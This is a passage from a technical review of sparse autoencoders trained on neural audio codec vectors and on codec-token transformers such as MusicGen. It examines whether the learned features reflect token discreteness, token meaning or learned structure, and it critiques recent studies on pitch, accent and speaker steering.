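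All this follows from the definition of RVQ, not from an experiment. It proves that a perfect dictionary exists, but not that training would find it.

### Obstacles to finding the codewords

With ReLU, an SAE feature is active wherever a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold. This makes later codebook levels hard to detect, even in the earlier example with two levels. Its level-1 codewords were (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −2), and its level-2 codewords were (0.25, 0), (−0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25). Three of the nine possible codec vectors are:

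| Codec vector | Level-1 token | Level-2 token |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.75, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1.75, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (2.25, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A detector for level-2 token 1 should be active on (−1.75, 1) and (2.25, 1) but not on (1.75, 1), which lies on the line between them. No ReLU feature can do this, because a weighted sum that exceeds a threshold at two points also exceeds it everywhere between them. A ReLU feature can easily detect level-1 token 1, since only that token's codec vectors have a first coordinate above 1.

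If every combination of tokens can occur, a ReLU feature can detect a level-2 codeword $c$ exactly only when there is a direction $w$ that satisfies the following condition for every other level-2 codeword $c'$:

$$w \cdot (c - c') > \max_{a \in C_1} w \cdot a - \min_{a \in C_1} w \cdot a$$

The left side is the gap between the two level-2 codewords along $w$, and the right side is the spread of the level-1 codewords along $w$. 128 dimensions offer many more directions than two, but level 1 has 1,024 codewords, which are usually larger than the corrections. For a level-8 codeword, the gap would have to exceed the combined spread of seven earlier levels. An SAE should therefore detect level-1 tokens best and level-8 tokens worst.

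A TopK SAE compares features with each other instead of using fixed thresholds, so this proof doesn't cover it. But a TopK SAE still makes mistakes when directions overlap. Suppose that all 8,192 codewords had length one and pointed in random directions. A codec vector's dot product with one of its own codewords would then average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 because of the other seven. Its dot product with an absent codeword would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Any one absent codeword is unlikely to have a larger dot product than a present one, but there are 8,184 absent codewords. A TopK SAE with $k = 8$ that used the codewords in its encoder would select about six of the right ones and two wrong ones. RVQ avoids this problem by subtracting each codeword before selecting the next, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all its features in one pass.

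An SAE that often selects the wrong codewords might still learn the right dictionary. The closest evidence comes from a version of Korznikov's artificial data in which all 3,200 directions were equally common, much as a codec's tokens occur fairly evenly within a level. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, although each vector combined about 20 of them in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than EnCodec. The other three designs recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch instead of per vector, recovered 3 directions while explaining about 67% of the variance. So a TopK SAE could plausibly learn EnCodec's codewords, but good reconstruction alone would not prove that it had.

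Codewords also get smaller from level to level, which the artificial data doesn't reproduce. If their length halved at each level and the levels were uncorrelated, the first three levels would account for 98% of the variance. An SAE with three active features could then ignore the other five levels and lose only about 2%. If the length fell by only a tenth per level, ignoring level 8 alone would lose about 5%. A researcher would need to measure this decline in the codec before deciding how many active features to allow.

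Other dictionaries also work as well as the codec's own. Adding the same vector to every level-1 codeword and subtracting it from every level-2 codeword leaves all the sums unchanged. In the small example, using (0.25, 0) as that vector turns the first level-2 codeword into zero, so any frame with that token needs one active feature instead of two. This dictionary would therefore do better than the codec's own under a sparsity penalty. With 1,024 codewords per level, the reduction in active features is tiny, but an SAE that doesn't match the codebooks exactly could still have found an equally good solution.

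Low-dimensional codebooks create a more serious ambiguity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made artificial vectors by adding eight of 100 directions at a time, each with a weight of 1, just as a codec adds eight codewords. They trained several TopK SAEs on these vectors from different random starting points. Eighty of the directions were spread over all 32 dimensions and reappeared in nearly every SAE. The other 20 lay in a single plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs tended to find the same plane but divided it into different directions.

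DAC's codewords might behave like those 20 directions, because DAC's low-dimensional codebook search confines all 1,024 codewords of a level to a few of the codec vector's dimensions. An SAE might find those dimensions for each level without finding the codewords. But DAC always uses exactly one codeword per level, so its codewords may be easier to tell apart than Gerasimov's directions, several of which could occur together.

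BigCodec avoids most of these difficulties because it has one codebook. Each of its codec vectors is a single codeword, so an SAE could act as a lookup table, as it can for text embeddings. If an SAE reconstructed BigCodec's vectors much better than EnCodec's, it would probably be because EnCodec adds several codewords together, not because its tokens carry less meaning.

### What changes after a transformer layer

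Multiplying a codec vector by a weight matrix $W$ leaves the sparse code intact:

$$W\hat{v} = W(Cb) = (WC)b$$

The list of active entries stays the same even though the directions change. Heap and colleagues use this argument to explain why a network with random weights might preserve sparse structure in its input. The argument also applies to the summed embeddings that a transformer such as MusicGen takes as input instead of codec vectors.

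The equation no longer holds after the rest of a transformer layer, because attention adds information from earlier positions and the nonlinear part of the layer gives a different output for a sum of embeddings than for the embeddings one at a time. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2024) argues that a text SAE nevertheless learns many features that correspond to simple input statistics. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the residual stream at position $i$ can take up to $V^i$ values, so exact repetition soon becomes rare. But the vectors often stay close to what the most recent tokens alone would produce. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations for 38,000 prompts with activations for single tokens. In all the models and layers they tested, the vector for a full prompt was very similar to the vector for some single token, often the prompt's last one. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens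 were generally enough to approximate the vector at any depth.

The last position in a codec transformer usually contains several tokens. MusicGen sums the embeddings of four tokens, so the same input vector rarely occurs twice, but each of the model's 8,192 embeddings occurs often. If discreteness explains why SAEs succeed, an SAE should therefore learn features for single embeddings within the sum, which it must separate from the other three embeddings and from context.

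### Token detectors in text models

Token detectors make up a large share of the features that SAEs learn on text. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35 to 45% of the features in a public set of GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They think this is because some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others, so an SAE can reduce its average error most by memorizing the frequent ones. Their finding that the error was lower for more common tokens supports this explanation. A minority of the features in layer 8 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

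*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. Across the configurations it examined, including Gemma 3, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. Some of these features came from layer 27 of a 12-billion-parameter model, so token detectors aren't confined to small models or early layers.

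An SAE benefits less from favoring a few inputs when it is trained on codec tokens, because they occur much more evenly than words do. A codec's total vocabulary is also small enough for a dictionary of ordinary size to cover. The SAE might therefore learn a detector for every token, whereas text SAEs learn detectors for common tokens and shared detectors for rarer ones.

Dooms and Wilhelm found a way to take most token detectors out of the dictionary. They gave the SAE a table with one vector $L_t$ for each token $t$ and added that vector to the reconstruction:

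$$\hat{x} = Dz + c + L_t$$

The table starts with the model's activation for each token without context, and training then adjusts it. Because the table supplies the token's usual vector, the features can specialize in what context adds. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this tokenized SAE matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. Across GPT-2's layers, the tokenized SAEs reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores six to ten times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features were active on any single token.

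The two researchers also rated 20 features per SAE without knowing which SAE they came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings), average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. They warn that so few features give only a preliminary indication.

A codec version would need one table per level:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c + \sum_{k=1}^{N} L_k[q_k]$$

On codec vectors, the tables could store the codewords and reconstruct every vector exactly, leaving nothing for the SAE features to reconstruct. In a transformer that reads codec tokens, the tables would remove what each token contributes on its own, and the remaining features would have to depend on context or on combinations of tokens. Comparing SAEs with and without such tables would measure how many features come from discreteness alone.

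### Fixed embeddings and random weights

Heap and colleagues tested the same question on text without changing the SAE. They changed the transformer instead, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
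| Fully re-randomized | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
| Step 0 | Random, but fixed for each token | The original random values from before training |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

They measured naming with a method called fuzzing. A language model first describes a feature from passages where the feature is active. The model then reads new passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

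In many settings, especially in the larger models, the randomized versions scored close to the trained one, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in Pythia-70M. This agrees with an earlier result by Bricken's group, whose naming scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In reconstruction, too, the randomized versions were closer to the trained model than to the control. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its current title makes the narrower claim that the metrics fail to distinguish the models.

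The trained and randomized models differ more clearly in how many tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is low if a feature is active on only one token and high if its activity is spread over many. They also published details of a random sample of features from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table below gives averages for the ten sampled features from the first half of each version, two from every fourth layer:

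| | Fuzzing score | Entropy, layers 0 to 8 | Entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Ten features are too few for precise averages, but the pattern matches the paper's larger samples. In the trained model, entropy rises with depth, while in the randomized models most features remain specific to one token or a few. Some features in the trained model also respond to many different tokens (high entropy) and still have a good description (high score). These features are the study's best support for the learned-structure account, because the randomized models generally score worse on features that respond to more varied tokens.

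The control gives every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the activations carry no information about the text. No description of the text could predict them, so any sound measure should give a score near 0.5. The control confirms that fuzzing doesn't reward empty descriptions, but it removes token identity and repetition together, so it can't separate their effects.

The fully re-randomized model is better evidence for the discreteness account. Its embedding for "cat" is a random vector with no special relation to its embedding for "dog", and no layer has learned anything about language. It keeps only the fixed mapping from each token to its vector. If an SAE on this model can still score well, fixed vectors for recurring tokens must be enough to produce features that pass the test.

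Heap and colleagues also found evidence that discreteness does not fully explain why activations can be reconstructed sparsely. They passed artificial data through a small network with random weights and trained SAEs on its output. The output was almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely when the input was continuous Gaussian noise as when the input was sparse, so a random network can create some sparse structure of its own. Language may also be a favorable case for SAEs trained on random models, since an earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

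### What the labeller contributes

The discreteness account explains why a random transformer has token detectors, but not why they can be labelled. In Heap's study, the labels came from a large language model that could read the text, so they could draw on token meanings that the transformer under study had not learned.

The labeller sometimes gave a feature a meaning it doesn't have. One feature in a randomized model was active on "hand", and three of its five printed examples were the phrase "on the other hand", but the labeller described it as referring to body parts or objects held in the hand. The feature still scored 0.917, because a judge can find the right marks just by looking for "hand". Another feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the labeller described it as people or entities with authority over something.

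A high fuzzing score for a token detector therefore requires a token that the labeller can recognize when it appears again. Even a token number with no meaning would do. If researchers played the labeller sound instead, it would have to pick out a single token's contribution to a 13-millisecond EnCodec frame. The same SAE on the same codec transformer could thus score high when the labeller reads token numbers and low when it listens to the audio.

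This difference is hard to see in text, because recognizing the token "hand" and understanding the word are nearly the same task for a reader. Heap's result is compatible with the token-meaning account because random weights remove what the transformer has learned but leave the text as readable as before.

### Later tests against random baselines

Studies from 2026 support Heap's warning about naming scores and suggest better ways to compare models. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

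Most of the stable features disappeared when the training was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the SAEs could still get high naming scores. Feature stability therefore separates the trained model from the random one much better than naming does, and measuring it needs no labeller, so it would work equally well on sound.

One possible reason a random model produces unstable features is that the SAEs were too small to give each token its own feature. With enough features, a lookup table should come out the same every time. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had 16,384 features, so many tokens had to share, and each SAE may have grouped them differently. EnCodec at 6 kbps and MusicGen each have only 8,192 tokens, so 16,384 features could cover them all. SAEs trained on a random codec transformer might then find the same token detectors every time, in which case stability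 alone would no longer be good evidence that the model had learned anything.

On ordinary GPT-2, the unstable features tended to be simpler. Their descriptions mentioned a substring 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases and grammatical constructions. Removing unstable features also affected reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones. Many token-level features can therefore make a dictionary look rich while contributing little to the model's output.

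Korznikov's group randomized parts of the SAE but kept the trained language model. When they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder, the SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal SAE. With random encoder directions, it explained 60%. These baselines keep both the recurring tokens and their meanings, so they can't be used to separate the two accounts. But they show how well an SAE can reconstruct its input with directions it never learned, so they are a useful comparison for any SAE on codec vectors.

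### The same experiment on codec tokens

Heap's experiment would carry over directly to a transformer that reads codec tokens. A researcher would train SAEs on the trained transformer, on a copy with random weights and fixed embeddings, and on a control with new random embeddings at every occurrence. All three accounts predict that the control will fail. They also agree that the random copy will do well if the labeller sees token numbers and the SAE can separate the embeddings. The accounts differ when the labeller has to describe sound:

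| | Random weights | Trained weights, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Discreteness** | Scores about as high as for random transformers on text | Little better than random weights |
| **Token-meaning** | Low, except for tokens with nameable content, such as level 1 of a distilled codec | Still low where the tokens have no nameable content |
| **Learned-structure** | Low, with few features beyond token detectors | Much higher, with describable features that respond to many different tokens |

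Low scores with random weights would count against the discreteness account only if the labeller could describe sounds reliably. Researchers could check this first on features whose content is already known, such as silence or a basic drum sound, which some reconstruction-only codecs mark with a few tokens. The comparison between SpeechTokenizer's level 1 and a late level would also work on transformers with random weights, and higher naming scores at level 1 would again support the token-meaning account.

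The random baseline is also less random for audio than for text, because randomizing the transformer leaves the codec trained, and the tokens keep any structure its encoder learned. If listeners can name a feature in the randomized transformer, that feature might reflect what the codec learned about sound. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test detectors for the codec's tokens directly and see whether listeners give them the same names.

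No one appears to have published this experiment. Heap's and Gerasimov's groups both ran their random-model tests on text. MusicGen would be a practical model to try first because it can run on audio tokens alone. The SAE would need at least four active features per step to represent the tokens, plus more for context.

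## Sparse autoencoders trained on codec vectors

An SAE trained on a codec's own vectors learns only from the codec's representation, before any transformer has modeled the tokens. Three studies have trained such SAEs, one on music and two, from the same group, on speech. None of them asked listeners or a language model to describe individual features. The music study and the first speech study tested whether a linear probe could predict a known property, such as pitch or accent, from the features. The music study and the second speech study edited the features and examined how the sound changed.

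### Pitch, loudness and timbre in music

Paek and colleagues used about 31 hours of music: 11.7 hours of pop and rock singing, 11.2 hours of four-part chorales, 7.8 hours of drums, and just under an hour of guitar and piano. They compared EnCodec and WavTokenizer with DiffRhythm's continuous encoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) without a codebook. For each, they trained SAEs of five sizes, from 2,048 to 16,384 features, with five L1 penalty strengths.

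They don't state whether they took the codec vectors before or after quantization. They call both codec spaces discrete, which suggests they took them after. Vector size doesn't settle the question, because it is the same before and after quantization (128 entries for EnCodec, 512 for WavTokenizer). The difference matters because only the quantized vectors are exact sums of codewords.

The group report what share of the features was inactive. The table converts these shares into numbers of active features for the smallest and largest dictionaries, assuming that the full range applies to both:

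| | Share inactive | Active out of 2,048 | Active out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm's VAE | 65 to 98% | 41 to 717 | 328 to 5,734 |
| EnCodec | 55 to 95% | 102 to 922 | 819 to 7,373 |
| WavTokenizer | 99.3 to 99.9% | 2 to 14 | 16 to 115 |

The sparsest EnCodec SAE used about 820 of its 16,384 features to rebuild a vector with 128 entries. With the codewords as its dictionary, it would have needed at most 32, one per codebook. It evidently did not learn EnCodec's codebooks, and EnCodec's SAEs were no sparser than those on the continuous VAE. This counts against the discreteness account, but that account's main prediction was about reconstruction, for which the group report only that larger dictionaries did better.

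The design of these SAEs may be partly responsible. Paek and colleagues rescale the activations to a fixed overall size before decoding, which prevents artifacts when they edit features. In their equations, the L1 penalty applies to the activations before this rescaling. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking all activations equally, without changing the reconstruction, so the penalty does less to turn features off.

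The linear probes assigned each frame one of 66 notes, one of 20 levels of loudness and one of 20 levels of timbre. The group used the spectral centroid, which is roughly how bright a sound is, as a proxy for timbre. The probes were most accurate for pitch, scoring 0.75 to 0.87 at every level of sparsity. For loudness, accuracy was 0.56 to 0.63 with EnCodec and 0.17 to 0.49 with the other two. For timbre, it was 0.17 to 0.46.

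Guessing among 66 equally common notes would be right 1.5% of the time, so the features carry pitch. The labels are rough, though, since every frame gets a single note even in four-part chorales and drum recordings, which make up 19 of the 31 hours. The loudness and timbre results are harder to judge because the levels are equally wide but probably not equally common, so always guessing the most common one could be right much more than 5% of the time. The group also give no accuracy for probes trained directly on the codec vectors, so we can't tell whether the SAE made any property easier to read.

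To edit a recording, the group added a multiple of a probe's weights, such as those for the note C5, to the SAE features and decoded the result. When they edited a chord from the chorales, encoded with EnCodec, they found that mainly the intended property changed. But such an edit can change thousands of features at once, so the example doesn't show that a single feature represents C5. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, the edit also moves the codec vector in one fixed direction, apart from the rescaling, and a probe on the codec vectors could supply such a direction without an SAE.

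The probes also showed how DiffRhythm turns noise into a song over 32 steps. On average across 500 written prompts, pitch settled first, at about step 21, then timbre, and loudness was still changing at the end.

### Why WavTokenizer needs so few features

Paek and colleagues take WavTokenizer's high sparsity as a sign that its tokens "already encode highly disentangled features", meaning that different features encode different properties of the sound. But an SAE could reach the same sparsity just by learning the codebook.

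WavTokenizer has one codebook and produces 40 or 75 tokens a second, depending on the version. *WavTokenizer* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried codebooks of up to 16,384 codewords and settled on 4,096, because speech made little use of the rest. If the SAEs were trained on vectors after quantization, they saw at most 4,096 different vectors, and four of the five dictionaries had enough features for one per codeword. A complete lookup table would activate only one feature per frame, but the reported range corresponds to about 4 to 29 active features in a dictionary of 4,096, so the SAEs did not learn a complete table. They may have learned a partial one, in which each feature covers a group of similar codewords.

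Another possible explanation is that WavTokenizer's vectors vary in very few dimensions. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, retrained WavTokenizer on audiobooks and found that 4 of its 512 dimensions account for 99% of the variance, even though the codec uses all 4,096 codewords. They trace this to the start of training, when the encoder has learned only the strongest directions in its data. The quantizer has few bits, so it drops the weaker directions, and the commitment loss then keeps them from growing. Any vector in a four-dimensional space is a weighted sum of at most four suitably chosen directions, so an SAE could reconstruct such vectors from very few features even if the features had no meaning. It could do so equally well before and after quantization. The version of WavTokenizer that Paek's group used may vary in more dimensions, since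 Zhao and colleagues trained their own.

Training SAEs on a different version of the codec could help distinguish between the two explanations. When Zhao and colleagues trained the codec without its quantizer for the first 43 of 100 epochs, the number of effective dimensions rose from 4 to 11, and all 4,096 codewords were still in use. If SAEs learn the codebook, they should need no more active features on this version than before, because codewords are easier to tell apart when they spread over more dimensions. If they do need more, low dimension was probably the cause.

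An even simpler test would be to count how many different tokens each feature activates on, as Heap's group did for text. A feature that covers a few similar codewords would activate on few tokens, while a feature for a property such as brightness should activate on many.

The meaning of the pitch result also depends on the missing detail of whether the vectors came before or after quantization. If they came after, each WavTokenizer token always produces the same SAE features, so the probe can't do better than guessing each token's most common note. An accuracy of at least 0.75 would then mean that a single token usually identifies the note, which would make these the most nameable tokens of any reconstruction-only codec so far. If the vectors came before quantization, the pitch information might be lost when the codec chooses a token. Counting how often each note occurs with each token would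 show whether the tokens identify notes, and it doesn't require an SAE.

### Accent in averaged speech vectors

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (March 2026) looked for accent information in EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. They do specify that the vectors come after quantization. They averaged the vectors over each recording, up to 30 seconds, and trained TopK SAEs on the averages. The recordings come from 11 datasets of English speech with self-reported accents. One task was to distinguish North American speakers ("US") from British ones ("UK"), and the other was to distinguish US speakers from those with accents from elsewhere.

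For each codec, the group trained 16 SAEs, combining four dictionary sizes (2, 5, 10 or 20 times the number of entries in the vector) with four numbers of active features (5, 10, 25 or 50% of the number of entries). They then used a linear classifier to identify the accent, once from the averaged vector and once from the SAE features. The score is macro-F1, which gives both accents equal weight regardless of how many recordings each has. In the US–UK task, always answering "US" would be right for 69.9% of the recordings but would score only 41.1. Wang and colleagues measure interpretability as the change in F1 from the averaged vector to the SAE features.

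On this measure, DAC came first in 13 of the 16 settings for US and UK accents, and SpeechTokenizer came first in 14 of 16 for the other task. DAC's three losses in the US–UK task were all to SpeechTokenizer, with 5% of features active. DAC therefore led mainly in settings with more active features, which are a weaker test. The averaged vector scores a change of 0 by definition, so an SAE can do well just by preserving its input, even if its features aren't interpretable. With 25% or more of features active, all the codecs approached 0.

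The measure also doesn't account for how well the accent can be identified in the first place. At 5%, SpeechTokenizer's features still scored about 87 on average and DAC's about 73. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues argue in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* that a linear probe can show that a representation works without showing that its evidence lies in interpretable features, and nobody here checked what any one feature responds to.

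Averaging removes most of the structure that the discreteness account depends on. If $b_t$ marks the tokens of frame $t$ and $C$ contains all the codewords, as before, the average over $T$ frames is

$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C b_t = C\bar{b}$$

where $\bar{b}$ gives the share of frames in which each token occurs. A single EnCodec frame at 6 kbps has only 8 active entries, but thirty seconds contain 2,250 frames, so $\bar{b}$ can have thousands, and the averages hardly ever repeat. An SAE on such averages has little chance of learning token detectors. It could still learn that certain groups of tokens are more common in some recordings than in others, which is a sensible way to look for accent but says little about single tokens.

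### Which features are active, and how strongly

The March study separates two kinds of information in the SAE features. The "position" version records only which features are active, replacing each active value with 1. The "magnitude" version lists the active values from largest to smallest without recording which features they belong to. If feature 12 has the value 0.9 and feature 40 has 0.3 in one recording, while features 7 and 3 have those values in another, the recordings differ in position but not in magnitude.

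The table gives results for US and UK accents at 5%, averaged over the four dictionary sizes:

| | EnCodec, 6 kbps | DAC | Mimi | SpeechTokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the vector | 128 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Active features | 7 | 52 | 26 | 52 |
| F1 from the averaged vector | 80.2 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Change with full SAE features | −18.2 | −6.4 | −8.2 | −5.5 |
| Change with position only | −35.5 | −10.7 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
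| Change with magnitude only | −22.9 | −4.5 | −26.3 | −26.0 |

In the distilled codecs, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, knowing which features are active is nearly as good as having the full features, while knowing only their strengths is much worse. In the reconstruction-only codecs, DAC and EnCodec, the strengths are more useful than knowing which features are active. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled codecs encode accent mainly in which features are active, while reconstruction-only codecs encode it mainly in how strongly features are active.

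The evidence is convincing for the distilled codecs, where the gap is 17 to 19 points. The gap makes sense because accents differ in their speech sounds and distillation makes level 1 follow those sounds. For example, an SAE feature in SpeechTokenizer might be active when a recording contains many "r" sounds after vowels, which most American speakers pronounce and many British speakers don't. The token-meaning account predicts this kind of feature for such codecs, although nobody has checked whether it exists.

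The evidence is much weaker for the reconstruction-only codecs. EnCodec's position-only score with the smallest dictionary is 41.1, exactly what always answering "US" would give, so the classifier probably learned nothing. With the next larger dictionary, position now does better than magnitude. In DAC the gap is only about 6 points, and magnitudes alone did better than the full features, which include the same magnitudes. It is also surprising that a sorted list of magnitudes, with no record of which features they belong to, would carry information about accent. The list could reflect how noisy a recording is, or how long, since an average over a few seconds usually lies farther from the overall mean than an average over thirty. If the 11 datasets differ in length or recording quality as well as in accent, a classifier could use those differences. Testing it on datasets left out of training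 would show how much it relies on them.

The comparison between codecs also depends on how many features each SAE may use. Wang and colleagues set this number as a percentage of the vector's entries so that no codec would have an unfair advantage. At 5%, EnCodec's SAE gets 7 active features and DAC's gets 52, which they acknowledge may affect the comparison.

DAC's vectors also have far fewer independent dimensions than entries. *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAC, describes how the codec looks up codewords in 8 or 32 dimensions and then maps them to 1,024. According to *Singing finetuned DAC*, a model card for an adapted version, the 24 kHz model has 32 codebooks of 8 dimensions each. If so, its codec vectors vary in at most 32 × 8 = 256 dimensions. DAC's 52 active features would then amount to at least 20%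 of the dimensions in use, compared with 5.5% for EnCodec's 7. This could explain much of EnCodec's larger loss even if the two codecs encode accent in the same way.

### The same codec at three bitrates

Comparing EnCodec at different bitrates avoids this problem. At 1.5, 6 and 12 kbps it uses 2, 8 and 16 codebooks, but the vector always has 128 entries and the SAE always has 7 active features at the 5% setting. With a dictionary twice the size of the vector, F1 changed by −7.25 at 1.5 kbps, −17.25 at 6 kbps and −17.78 at 12 kbps. The lowest bitrate did best with every dictionary size, at both 5% and 10%.

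Accent was about equally easy to identify from the three averaged vectors, with F1 scores of 81.1, 80.2 and 80.2. The later codebooks therefore add almost nothing to help a linear classifier distinguish US from UK speakers, but they make accent harder to recover from a few SAE features. Wang and colleagues suggest that accent is easier to separate with fewer codebooks. That would fit the discreteness account, since two codewords per frame are closer than eight to the one token used in text.

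A simpler reason is that the SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, not to preserve information about accent. The later codebooks add details of the voice and the recording, and an SAE with only 7 active features has to drop some other information to represent them. This could also happen with continuous vectors. Going from 8 to 16 codebooks made little further difference at 5%, perhaps because the later corrections are small.

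### Steering age, gender and accent

In September, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published a second paper with the same main title, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on single frames instead of averages over recordings, again after quantization, and edited the features to see whether the decoded speech would change. They also added a fifth codec, the 12 Hz tokenizer of the speech generator Qwen3-TTS, and extended the study from accent to age and gender. Each dictionary had ten times as many features as the codec vector had entries, and the number of active features was 10% of the number of entries, or 13 for EnCodec and 103 for DAC.

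To find features related to a trait, the group counted the frames in which each feature was active and averaged the counts over the recordings in each of two groups, such as women and men. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are these averages for a feature, its score is

$$s = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{r_1 + r_2 + 100\,\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the median of $r_1 + r_2$ over features that are ever active. They took the 30 features with the highest scores and the 30 with the lowest. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set the active "female" features to $-\alpha$ and the active "male" features to $+\alpha$, for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 20, and left inactive features alone. Trained classifiers then judged the decoded speech.

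Gender was the easiest trait to change. Recordings of women moved close to a female probability of zero in all five codecs. Recordings of men moved close to 1 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen codec, but changed less in DAC and EnCodec. Making older speakers sound younger worked in every codec, but making young speakers sound older was less reliable. SpeechTokenizer produced the largest increase, to a predicted age of 52, while EnCodec's speakers never sounded older than they had before the edit. Accent was harder to control, and larger values of $\alpha$ sometimes weakened the effect.

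Many of the large shifts already appeared at $\alpha = 0$, where the edit sets both groups of features to zero, so steering from female to male is the same edit as steering from male to female. This edit sharply lowered the female probability for women in every codec, and in three codecs the corresponding edit for accent made British speakers sound more American. These edits may remove evidence of the original trait or damage the speech enough to mislead the classifier, but they can't add a male voice or an American accent, because they only remove features. The shifts that keep growing with $\alpha$, such as those from male to female in Mimi, are better evidence that the chosen features carry the trait.

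The group also tested randomly chosen features in Mimi, which produced smaller shifts and hardly any for gender. This supports their method of choosing features, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A random feature is active in only about 1% of frames on average, so steering it usually changes nothing. The score used to choose features favors common ones, because the large constant in its denominator limits a feature of median frequency to a score of at most 0.01, even if it is active only for women. A better baseline would use random features that are active as often as the chosen ones. The group also chose the features on the same recordings they used for the evaluation, so it isn't clear how well the choice would carry over to new speakers.

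Steering generally made the words harder for a speech recognizer to identify and lowered an automatic rating of sound quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features don't fully separate speaker traits from the rest of the speech. Mimi preserved the words and sound quality better than the Qwen codec for a similar change in gender. By contrast, Mimi ranked below DAC and SpeechTokenizer in March. A codec whose features preserve accent well for a classifier may not have the features that can be edited most cleanly.

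The September results also partly test the position-magnitude split, although the group did not repeat that analysis on single frames. Their score depends only on how often a feature is active, so it can't detect a trait that shows only in how strongly features are active. If reconstruction-only codecs encode traits mainly in that strength, steering should work less well in EnCodec and DAC. Male-to-female steering did work less well in both, and steering in EnCodec also failed to make young speakers sound older. But these codecs had quite different numbers of active features, and EnCodec's 13 active features may again have been too few.

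Single quantized frames keep the one-codeword-per-level structure, so SAEs trained on them could learn token detectors. Most of these SAEs have too few features for one detector per codeword. The EnCodec SAE has 1,280 features for 8,192 codewords, and the Mimi SAE has 5,120 for 16,384. The SpeechTokenizer SAE has enough, with 10,240 features for 8,192 codewords. The group do not report comparing its feature directions with the codewords, which would show whether the features that change a speaker's apparent age or gender detect single tokens or combine many of them.

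## Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers that read codec tokens

A transformer that predicts codec tokens is the closest audio equivalent of a language model. The main SAE studies of such models cover MusicGen and two speech generators. MusicGen is the better test of the token-meaning account because it can run on EnCodec tokens alone. The speech generators also receive the text to be spoken, so their features could get their meaning from the words.

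### From music clips to 4,697 features

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, used about 160,000 music clips, most about ten seconds long. They ran the clips through MusicGen Large and MusicGen Small without text descriptions, so the models received only EnCodec tokens. They collected activation vectors from layers 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46 of MusicGen Large (2,048 entries per vector) and layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 of MusicGen Small (1,024 entries per vector).

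For every layer they trained four TopK SAEs, with 32 or 100 active features and a dictionary 4 or 32 times the size of the vector. The dictionaries for MusicGen Large therefore have 8,192 or 65,536 features. The smaller size happens to equal the number of MusicGen's token embeddings, so a dictionary of that size could consist entirely of token detectors, one per token.

A ten-second clip has about 500 steps, and the SAE gives a separate list of feature activations for each. The group averaged each feature over the clip. If $a_{i,j,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ of clip $j$, which has $T_j$ steps, the average is

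$$\mu_{i,j} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} a_{i,j,t}$$

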